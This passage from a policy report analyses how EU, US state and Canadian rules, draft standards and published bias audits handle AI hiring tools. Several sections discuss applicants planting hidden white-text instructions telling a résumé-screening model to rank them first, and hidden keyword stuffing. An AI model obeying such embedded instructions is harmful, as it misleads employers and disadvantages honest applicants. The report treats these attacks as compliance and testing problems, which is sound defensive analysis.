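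Article 15 is also difficult to apply because it covers whole systems, while most research tests models. A résumé screener, for example, includes a file converter, a database and the page on which recruiters see the ranking, as well as the scoring model. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component and then combine the results. This is a sensible reading of paragraph 5, which lists several components separately. But separate tests can miss problems caused by the way components interact, as when a converter passes white text on to the scoring model. Nolte and colleagues recognise that such interdependencies complicate the assessment, and suggest formally describing the evaluation of the whole system.

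The Act also does not define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance. One could measure consistency by how much a robustness score varies over time, but some variation is unavoidable, and nobody has decided how much is acceptable. Paragraph 4 mentions both technical and organisational measures, but paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. For a screener, one useful organisational measure would be having a recruiter open the original file of every shortlisted candidate. Nolte and colleagues are unsure whether providers have to take organisational measures against attacks. Deployers, however, must take them to ensure they use the system according to its instructions.

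### Whether an applicant can be an unauthorised third party

Paragraph 5 suits a hacker who breaks into a vendor's servers. It suits an applicant less well, because the employer asked the applicant to send a document. The duties do not yet apply, so no court has had to decide the question. The likeliest answers seem to be these:

| What the applicant sends | Likely provision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
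| A truthful résumé that scores differently as a PDF and as plain text | 15(4) | The system is inconsistent and nobody is attacking it |
| A truthful résumé rewritten in the advertisement's vocabulary | 15(4) if the score changes a lot, otherwise neither | The applicant is not trying to cause a mistake |
| White text that tells the model to rank the applicant first | 15(5) | The applicant had no permission to instruct the model |
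| White text that lists skills the applicant lacks | Probably 15(5) | It is designed to cause a mistake, though old keyword filters have the same weakness |
| A visible but invented degree | Probably neither | A human reader would believe it too |

An applicant is clearly a third party, since they are neither the provider nor the deployer, but it is harder to say whether they are "unauthorised". If the word describes the person, an invited applicant is authorised and paragraph 5 does not apply. If it describes the conduct, an applicant who gives the screening model instructions is unauthorised, because they only had permission to submit a résumé.

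The second reading is more convincing because paragraph 5 also lists adversarial examples. People who use these are very often allowed to submit inputs. A spammer is allowed to send an email, and a bank customer is allowed to apply for a loan. If that permission put them outside paragraph 5, the reference to adversarial examples would cover only a small part of what researchers mean by the term.

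Recital 76 refers to "malicious third parties", but a recital cannot by itself narrow the binding text to exclude an applicant who wants a job. The argument for excluding such an applicant is reasonable, because they are not malicious in the ordinary sense. However, defining malice as a wish to do harm would also exclude a fraudster who wants only money.

Hidden keywords are a harder case than hidden instructions. Nolte and colleagues propose testing whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by replacing the AI model with a system that follows fixed, human-written rules and seeing whether the vulnerability disappears. An instruction such as "rank this candidate first" would have no effect on a simple keyword filter, so that vulnerability is specific to AI. A hidden list of programming languages would still get a candidate past the filter, so by this test hidden keywords exploit an ordinary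 system vulnerability. Paragraph 5 still requires resilience against ordinary vulnerabilities, but its list of measures covers only those specific to AI.

Honest tailoring does not fit paragraph 5 well. An applicant who changes "ran the tills" to "retail operations" to match the advertisement is trying to help the employer's tool reach the right answer. The Commission's examples indirectly support this reading. The Commission reasons that a tool that helps candidates tailor their CVs is not high-risk, because the candidate controls it and it operates outside the recruitment process. That example classifies the candidate's software and does not settle how the employer's software should respond, but the Commission evidently regards tailoring as normal.

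Paragraph 4 may still apply to the employer's tool. If the tool scores two truthful accounts of the same career at 55 and 85, it is inconsistent, and the inconsistency arises from its interaction with people. The applicant chose the words deliberately, but nobody intended the tool to be so sensitive to them. If paragraph 4 does apply, the provider would have to make the tool as resilient as possible, which is nominally a stricter duty than the one for hidden text.

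### Who checks compliance

A conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows that a product meets EU requirements. For some products, an outside organisation known as a notified body has to take part. The European Commission's *Article 43* explains that providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III must use internal control, without a notified body. These points include education, credit and employment, which covers hiring tools.

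The 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, did not change this. It rewrote the third paragraph of Article 43, on products such as medical devices, but left the second paragraph as it was. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 43* shows the old and new wording together. A recital in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also confirms that, within Annex III, notified bodies currently work only on biometric systems such as face recognition.

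Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation and declares that the product complies. New York requires an independent auditor, but the auditor has no duty to test for manipulation. So an employer could buy a tool that complies with both laws even though no outsider has tried to fool it.

An advantage of self-assessment is that the provider knows the system best and can test it during development, when a weakness is easiest to fix. But the provider also chooses the attacks and profits from a good result, and a reader of the final declaration would have no way to tell whether the attacks were weak.

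The Act does provide some checks on this:

- **New versions.** A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Replacing the underlying language model would probably qualify. Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance, for a system that continues to learn, do not.
- **Regulators.** National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and a hiring tool based on it, the EU's AI Office supervises the tool instead. The AI Office can order access to a system and appoint outside experts to help.
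- **Equality bodies.** National bodies that enforce rights such as non-discrimination can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. Their job gives them more reason to look for unequal treatment than for hidden text.
- **A change of procedure.** The Commission can require notified bodies for hiring and other Annex III tools through a delegated act, which is a measure that fills in or amends details of a law. It would have to consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

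The 2026 amendment also highlights a different way to show compliance, through a declaration of conformity that a provider issues under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital components. If the product meets that law's conditions, regulators must treat it as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements too, but, according to a recital, only as far as the declaration covers them. A declaration about encryption and software updates should therefore not count as evidence that a screener ignores hidden instructions.

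### The draft standards on attacks and bias

Because the Act sets no test, most of the detail will come from harmonised standards. The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Providers may show compliance in other ways, but once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. This gives a provider assessing its own hiring tool a strong incentive to do only what the standard requires.

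The draft European standard on attacks is prEN 18282. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as supporting Article 15(5). In May 2026 the draft went to the CEN enquiry, where national standards bodies comment and vote.

The draft standard includes definitions that fit résumé screening better than the Act's wording does. It defines an indirect prompt injection as an attack in which someone embeds instructions in data that an AI system later processes, to influence its behaviour "contrary to its intended use". The definition lists documents as one source of such data and does not depend on whether the attacker was authorised to submit them. If the final version keeps this wording, hidden instructions in a résumé will clearly fall within the standard.

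The draft's coverage of hidden keywords is less certain. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour, and illustrates it with noise patterns in images. Three hundred invisible words barely change the page a recruiter sees but greatly change the model's input. The draft's broader definition of model evasion might cover them. However, the draft addresses only AI-specific vulnerabilities, and hidden keywords may not qualify.

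Clause 11 of the draft is about verification and testing. The published sample gives the headings, which cover most of what a robustness test needs:

| Heading in clause 11 | What it could mean for a résumé screener |
|---|---|
| Life cycle triggers | Testing again when the vendor changes the language model |
| Identification of relevant adversarial attacks | Choosing hidden instructions and keywords over, say, noise in photographs |
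| Test design and execution | Deciding how many résumés to alter, and how many attempts to make on each |
| Attacker knowledge assumptions | Deciding whether the attacker has seen only the job advertisement or can try 500 versions on the same tool |
| Composite and red-team testing | Having people combine several attacks and look for new ones |
| Acceptance criteria | Deciding what result is good enough to sell the tool |

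The heading on attacker knowledge is especially welcome, because a tool that withstands an applicant who guesses once may still fail against one who can practise. Acceptance criteria matter even more, because without them a provider could test a tool thoroughly, get a terrible result and still declare it compliant.

The draft probably does not set numerical limits for particular kinds of system. Its contents page lists exploitation testing, red-team testing, acceptance criteria and the start of the next clause all on page 39, which leaves hardly any room for separate thresholds for hiring, credit and policing. A short clause could still usefully require providers to set their own limits in advance and justify them.

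If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the introduction also lets providers use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This is fair, because defences for language models are immature and a rigid rule could soon be out of date. But under internal control, no outsider reviews the justification before the tool goes on sale.

A companion draft, prEN 18283, covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias, and so relates to Article 10. Dividing the subjects this way leaves some important questions that neither draft clearly covers. For example, a provider could test its defence against hidden text without recording anyone's sex or ethnicity, then test for bias using only résumés without hidden text. It would never learn whether the defence wrongly rejects more applicants from one group. The cybersecurity draft includes an annex on how it interacts with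 other standards, but the annex is informative, so providers do not have to follow it.

Both texts were still drafts at their last known stage, and the Commission does not appear to have cited either in the Official Journal by early December 2026. Outsiders also struggle to follow their development. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up this problem on 27 November.

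### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The Commission wanted the standards by 30 April 2025, more than a year before prEN 18282 reached its enquiry. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. With the standards late and many national authorities not yet in place, the EU postponed these duties in July 2026. Articles 10 and 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, including hiring and credit tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

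The delay is defensible, because providers would otherwise have had to guess what "appropriate" robustness meant, but it also lets more tools avoid the duties. A system already on the market when the duties begin to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a vendor that sells one copy of a screener in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting Article 15. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Vendors that build on language models may find the exemption hard to keep, since they often replace the underlying model. If a vendor did keep it, applicants would have had years to learn how to get around the screener's old defences.

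## What other audit and assessment rules require

Colorado, California and Illinois regulate hiring tools, but none requires employers to test them for gaps between groups or for resistance to manipulation. Colorado's rules for insurers go further, as do Canada's rules for its own government departments.

### State laws without a testing duty

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on companies that make or use high-risk systems and required annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The state repealed the act in May 2026, before it took effect. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (*Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026) attribute the repeal to complaints from industry and the federal government, and describe the act's replacement as focused on transparency instead of discrimination.

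The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as employment, lending, housing and education. It covers any tool whose output affects the decision and is more than a trivial factor in it, a broader definition than New York's.

Vendors must tell their customers about a tool's known limitations and risks. A vendor that has found that hidden text raises scores would presumably have to disclose this. But the law doesn't require anyone to look for such problems, and vendors have a small reason not to, because they only have to disclose what they know. Vendors must also announce any update likely to have a material effect on the tool's outputs, which would usually include a new underlying language model.

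A rejected applicant can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence and may not simply default to the tool's output. This should help an honest applicant whose résumé the tool misread, but it does little to catch one who advanced by using hidden text. That applicant has no rejection to appeal, and nothing requires the reviewer to check successful applicants' files.

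The law also excludes activities related to technologies used for cybersecurity and fraud prevention. An employer might argue that this exclusion covers a filter that rejects résumés containing hidden text. If a court agreed, an honest applicant rejected by mistake would have no right under this law to an explanation or a review.

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) argues that companies need at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The October draft kept the January date, though the attorney general promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado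 AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). On 20 November, in *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still expected the law to start on time, the same day as separate Californian privacy rules on automated decisions.

California's civil rights regulations give employers a reason to test for bias but don't require it. They took effect on 1 October 2025 (California Civil Rights Council, *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*, 2025). When someone claims that a tool discriminates, evidence of anti-bias testing is relevant, and so is the lack of it. A court can also consider how recent and thorough the testing was, and what the employer did about the results (California Civil Rights Council, *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems*, 2025).

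Bloomberg Government's headline, *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry 'Backdoor' Mandate for Audits*, describes the rules fairly, but the mandate covers only bias audits. An employer that hired someone to test its résumé screener against attacks would probably get no credit under this clause unless the test also compared results across groups.

California's record-keeping rule may be its most useful provision for studying manipulation. Employers must keep applications and the inputs and outputs of automated systems for four years. An investigator with access to these records could search for résumés with hidden text and check how they scored, if the employer had kept the original files as well as the extracted text.

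Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0804* has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for those groups. Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment* notes that the act doesn't prescribe steps to prevent discriminatory outcomes. A cautious employer will still measure outcomes for different groups, since it could break the law without knowing that a gap exists, but it can choose its own method and keep the result private.

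Illinois employers must also tell workers when they use AI for these purposes. In May 2026 the Illinois Department of Human Rights proposed rules on how to give this notice, in *Artificial Intelligence in Employment (Public Act 103-0804)* (2026), but withdrew them within weeks. According to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026), the withdrawal is temporary and the act's duties still apply. A new version is unlikely to fill the testing gap, because the withdrawn AI provisions dealt only with notice.

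In both states, as under federal law, evidence about manipulation could matter once someone has shown a gap between groups. California's regulations adopt the federal Uniform Guidelines and cite them by their 1978 date, so California should be able to keep the validation rules even if the EEOC rescinds the guidelines.

A second Illinois law will add disparate-impact liability for employment, credit and public accommodations to the state's Human Rights Act from 1 January 2027. Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026) explains that a lender's criteria with a discriminatory effect must be necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate interest. A lender would struggle to show that a credit model meets this test if applicants can easily fool it.

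### Colorado's insurance rules

Insurance has its own regulators and has long used statistical testing. The American Academy of Actuaries (2025) describes algorithmic bias as a growing concern for actuaries, whose core work is to quantify risk accurately and set fair prices. A 2021 Colorado statute prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate. Senate Bill 26-189 treats insurers covered by that statute as already compliant in their insurance business, but not in hiring their own staff.

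The Colorado Division of Insurance has split its implementation of the statute into two parts. The first is a governance regulation that requires insurers to keep an inventory of their models and document how they test for unfair discrimination. It has applied to life insurers since November 2023, and the division extended it to car and health insurers in 2025. The second is a rule that would prescribe the test itself. The division published a draft for life insurers in September 2023 but had not adopted the rule when it extended the governance regulation.

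The draft's method differs from New York's in several ways. Life insurers generally don't ask applicants about their race, so the draft would have them estimate it from names and addresses, which New York forbids. An insurer would then compare approval rates, using a regression to control for factors such as age and policy size. If the approval rate for a minority group differed from that for white applicants by a statistically significant amount and by at least five percentage points, the insurer would have to investigate which data sources were responsible. A similar test would apply to premiums, with a threshold of 5%.

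This screen is much stricter than the federal four-fifths rule of thumb. If an insurer approved 90% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants, the impact ratio would be 0.93, well above the 0.8 threshold. Under Colorado's draft, the six-point gap would lead to further testing if it was statistically significant.

The draft doesn't cover manipulation, although insurance applicants have always had reasons to misrepresent themselves. Smokers may say they don't smoke, and insurers check such answers against medical records. Outside data can make deception harder, because an applicant can't easily edit a court record. But the statute also covers data on purchases and social media habits, which people can change once they learn that doing so gets them a better result from a model. The monitoring required by the governance regulation could detect this as a decline in the model's performance,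 but only after the manipulation had worked for a while.

### Canada's directive for government systems

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, which use automated systems for work such as sorting visa applications. It has been in force since 2019 and does not apply to private employers or lenders.

Before putting a system into use, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the decision, the people it affects, the data and the planned safeguards. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four impact levels, from little or no impact to very high impact, and the level determines how many precautions the department must take. Good safeguards can lower the score, so a system with 55% of the maximum risk points can move from level III to level II. The score does not measure how the system performs,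 and a department could complete the questionnaire without submitting any test cases.

The directive requires departments to test the data and the model for unintended bias before launch and to monitor outcomes afterwards, but it doesn't set a ratio or a pass mark. Departments must also assess security risks and choose safeguards under the government's general security policy. A careful department would probably include false or manipulated applications among these risks, especially for visas, where applicants have a lot to gain. But a department could consider only passwords and encryption and still appear to have complied.

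From level II upwards, a qualified outside reviewer must examine the system, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary. The department also publishes the impact assessment. Canada's directive therefore produces more public documentation than any of the three state laws. The reviewer may examine what happens when applicants try to fool the system, but the directive doesn't require it.

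### What voluntary frameworks and certificates show

Two widely used voluntary frameworks cover both fairness and resistance to attack. One is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. It recommends that organisations evaluate and document a system's security and resilience, and uses nearly the same wording for fairness and bias. It lists adversarial examples and data poisoning among common security concerns. It also recommends that people who didn't build the system, from inside or outside the organisation, help assess it.

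The framework lets organisations decide how much risk to accept, so a company can follow it closely and still sell a tool that applicants fool half the time. That flexibility is sensible in a document meant to cover everything from chatbots to medical scanners. NIST acknowledges in a separate publication on bias that zero risk is impossible. Somebody therefore has to set a limit for each use, and a voluntary framework can't require a strict one.

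ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls, justifies leaving out any listed control, audits itself and corrects problems. An annex lists fairness, robustness and security among the objectives it may want to consider. The organisation can get a certificate, which the NIST framework doesn't offer. A certification body reads its documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records, then usually returns every year for three years.

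Suppose a vendor identifies hidden text as a risk and tests 500 altered résumés. The score rises by more than ten points in 150 of them, an attack success rate of 30%. The vendor records the result, and a manager accepts the risk until the next release. An auditor might question that decision, but if the vendor followed its own procedures and could explain its reasoning, it could keep the same certificate that a competitor with an attack success rate of 1% would get.

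The certificate is still useful evidence that the vendor has assigned responsibility for such problems and has a way to handle newly discovered attacks. It also means that there are records an employer can ask to see, and the useful ones would be the test report, the threat model and a record of which version of the tool the vendor tested. An employer should also read the certificate's scope, because it may cover only part of the vendor's business and leave out the résumé screener.

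Colorado's repealed law would have given both frameworks some legal weight, because it used them as reference points for judging whether a company's risk management was reasonable. The replacement law doesn't mention either framework.

### The rules compared

| Rule and status | Measure group outcomes? | Test manipulated inputs? | Who tests | Pass mark | Results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
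| New York City, Local Law 144: in force | Yes | No | Independent auditor | None | Summary |
| EU AI Act, hiring and credit tools: **delayed** to 2 December 2027 | Must look for bias, but no set measure | Must resist attacks, but no set test | Provider | Provider sets its own | No, but the deployer gets tested robustness levels |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024: **repealed** before taking effect | Annual impact assessment, but no set ratio | No | Mainly the company using the tool | None | No |
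| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189: from 1 January 2027, detailed rules **proposed** | No | No | Nobody has to | None | No |
| California, civil rights regulations: in force | No, but testing counts as evidence | No | Employer, if it chooses | None | No |
| Illinois, Human Rights Act: in force, notice rules **withdrawn** | No | No | Employer, if it chooses | None | No |
| Colorado, insurance governance regulation: in force | Must document bias testing | No | Insurer | None | No, goes to the regulator |
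| Colorado, insurance testing rule: **proposed** in 2023 | Yes | No | Insurer | Gaps of five points or 5% trigger more testing | No, goes to the regulator |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making: in force | Must test for bias and monitor outcomes | Not specifically | Department, with peer review from level II | None | Assessment and peer review |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework: voluntary | Recommended | Recommended as part of security | Organisation | Organisation sets its own | No |
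| ISO/IEC 42001: voluntary | If the organisation identifies the risk | If the organisation identifies the risk | Organisation; certifier checks the process | Organisation sets its own | Certificate only |

Only two of the rules in the table, Local Law 144 and Colorado's draft for life insurers, prescribe a calculation, and both calculations compare groups. The EU Act and the NIST framework expressly address attacks on a model's inputs but let the company whose tool is being judged choose the test and the acceptable result. None of the rules in the table requires an outsider to attack the tool and publish the results.

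The newer state laws treat fairness and robustness more alike, because they don't require measuring either one. Colorado will rely mostly on notices and human review, while California and Illinois rely on the threat of a discrimination claim. That threat still gives employers more reason to test for fairness than for robustness.

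## What published bias audits contain

Local Law 144 makes employers post a summary of each bias audit, so outsiders can check what auditors do in practice. Gerchick and colleagues, who work at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits if each combination of tool, job type and year is counted separately. None of the audits dealt only with promotion.

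The collection covers about ten Fortune 500 companies, or 2% of the list. An industry survey found that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants, but many of them may not need an audit, because the law doesn't cover much of that software.

The city keeps no public register of audits, so the search took hundreds of hours. The team looked through careers pages, job advertisements and privacy policies, then through auditors' own websites, where one audit often led to several more. Some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. The team started saving permanent copies, but one report disappeared before they had checked the data they took from it, so they had to leave it out.

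### Why a missing audit proves little

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acting as job seekers examined the websites of 391 employers five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool is outside the law's scope because recruiters give other criteria equal weight. It might have sent the notice by email, or put the audit where the students couldn't find it. Two employers using the same software can have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can confirm compliance but not noncompliance.

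Employers also have a financial reason to withhold audits. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and point out that a discrimination case can cost much more. A published audit with a bad ratio could help someone bring such a case. An employer can keep a bad result private and risk a fine, or change how it uses the tool so that the law no longer applies. The published audits are therefore probably more favourable than a random sample would be.

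### The data behind the ratios

Three-quarters of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used historical data, from real applicants. Another 16% used test data, and the team couldn't tell which kind the remaining 9% used.

Some of the test data had little connection to the tool being audited. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a standard programming function that returns random numbers. If the sample is large enough, random scores will show similar results for every group, whatever the real tool does. In another audit, of an image analysis system sold by the recruitment software company HackerRank, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. These tests were possible because the city decided to set no requirements for test data. A rule that allowed auditors to use manipulated résumés, but set no requirements for them, could produce equally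 uninformative tests.

Readers often couldn't tell how much of the historical data came from the employer that posted the audit, because the law lets auditors pool records from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports that different employers had posted, which they call "silent duplicates". Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools made by the vendor HireVue probably shared some analyses. This can be legal, but the four reports may contain much less evidence than four independent audits would.

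The reports also left out basic facts. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires that date, and in 62% they couldn't find the job concerned. They often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 reports because the reports lacked version numbers. A robustness result would be nearly useless without a version number.

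### How missing data change the four-fifths results

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex.

This figure is compatible with the finding by Wright and colleagues that 96% of the ratios in their smaller collection were above 0.8, because theirs counts individual ratios rather than audits. If an audit reports 17 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one falls below is about 50%. Real ratios within an audit aren't independent, but the example shows how a large share of audits can contain a failure even when most ratios pass.

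Missing demographic data make both figures less certain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference they could make. Suppose that $n$ applicants are known to belong to a group, that the tool selected $s$ of them, and that $x$ further applicants have no recorded group. If all $x$ belong to this group, its selection rate must lie in the range

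$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

For example, suppose the tool selected 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, for a published ratio of 1, and that 30 more applicants didn't state their sex. If all 30 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 50/130, or 38%, and the true ratio would be 0.77, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

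By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they have the same mix of race and sex as the other applicants, the share falls to 28%. The team doubts that assumption too, because people who decline to answer may differ from those who answer.

Auditors could narrow the range without learning anyone's race or sex, because they usually know whether the tool selected each applicant whose race or sex is unknown. If it selected 15 of the 30 in the example, the worst case is that the 15 it rejected were all women and the 15 it selected were all men. The women's rate would be 50/115 and the men's 65/115, for a ratio of 0.77 again. But if the tool had selected 27 of the 30, the worst case would be 50/103 for women and 77/127 for men, a ratio of 0.80.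 Gerchick and colleagues calculate such ranges and recommend that auditors report results for people of unknown race or sex.

Some auditors and vendors described their results more confidently than the data justified. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit doesn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green.

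### Whether any published audit tested manipulation

Gerchick and colleagues don't mention any audit in which someone altered an application to see whether the score changed, or any that reported on a tool's stability or security. This is only weak evidence that no report contains such tests, because the researchers weren't looking for them. They recorded the items the law requires and some other features they noticed.

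Tests with manipulated inputs are probably rare in published audits. Nearly every audit in the collection compared only the groups named in the law, without adding age or disability, which suggests that few auditors do much unpaid extra work. But *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) found that published audits ranged from the bare ratios to much longer assessments of how a company manages its algorithms. One of the longer reports could include such a test, and someone would have to read all 44 reports to find out.

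HackerRank's plagiarism detector was audited for bias in 2023 and 2024, but Gerchick and colleagues had to leave it out of their analysis of impact ratios because being selected by the tool is bad for the applicant. A bias audit of a detector compares how often it flags each group, so a detector that flagged people at random could get excellent ratios. The audit doesn't have to report how many cheats the detector misses, or whether a candidate can evade it by renaming the variables in copied code.

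Published audits also can't show what vendors test privately. A vendor might run hundreds of manipulated résumés through its screener before every release, and Local Law 144 would not require it to disclose those tests. The vendor would have a legitimate reason to keep the details private, because applicants could use a list of the tricks that worked. But an employer or applicant who reads the public audit can't tell whether the vendor has done any such testing.

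### What auditors said about access and scope

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023, the law's first six months. Most liked the law's aims but agreed that it wasn't working well as an auditing regime.

Many interviewees complained about the law's scope. Those who knew how it was drafted said that vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition of the tools it covers. Some auditors' clients first asked whether an audit was worth the money.

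Getting data was harder than doing the calculations. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the records, and some vendors resisted releasing them. Non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers also made the data harder to get. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and said they had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data.

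Robustness testing would need a different kind of access, because the auditor has to submit new documents to the tool and see the scores. A vendor could allow this without sharing applicants' records, so it might be easier to arrange in some cases. Gerchick and colleagues recommend something similar for future laws, a connection that lets auditors run tests they choose without seeing the vendor's confidential code.

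In the interviews, auditors also described how much freedom they had in choosing data. One said that, acting in bad faith, "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditors who raised this said they would never do it, but readers of the published summary could not check. Others described practices that the city's rule forbids, such as guessing applicants' race or sex from their names. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male.

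These accounts are three years old, and auditors may have better data today. Sixteen people are also too few to show how common each problem was. But the freedom to choose favourable data would matter even more in a robustness test, where the tester chooses the attacks as well as the résumés.

### How the city has enforced the law

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises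 Improvements* reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. One company can account for several potential violations, and nobody has confirmed them all, so fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law.

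The 32 companies came from published Cornell University and ACLU lists of employers with bias audits. The review therefore found faults among employers that had at least tried to comply. It can't show how many other employers should have published an audit but didn't.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which conducted a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so they aren't neutral observers. But their account of the 32 companies agrees with DLA Piper's. They add that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and agreed to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying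 on them, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head at the time told the city council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill that gap when the law passed. Such an agency could check whether an auditor had divided two numbers correctly, but it would struggle to judge whether an attack on a language model was strong enough to be informative.

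New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has gained money, staff and a new research and analytics division in 2026 under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions one of several early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the AI strategy Levine set out in the autumn emphasises enforcing existing laws.

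That should make it riskier to ignore Local Law 144, though more staff don't by themselves improve the audits. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described tighter enforcement as something that could happen if the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations. Stricter enforcement also wouldn't add a test for manipulation. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

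Other states may not add many published audits. Connecticut's new law on automated hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires notices instead of bias audits, as Cunningham and Witt explain.

### A fuller audit in Barcelona

Auditors can examine far more than New York requires. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) studied Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers. Its analysts search a commercial platform called TalentClue, review the profiles it returns and send a shortlist to the employer. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022 and followed the process through seven stages, from the employer's request to the final choice.

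Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, analysts shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men, a ratio of 0.76. The ratio for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 was 0.79, while part-time and low-paid jobs showed no such gap. The records contained no candidates aged 55 or over, an age group that makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce, though a fault in the data may partly explain their absence.

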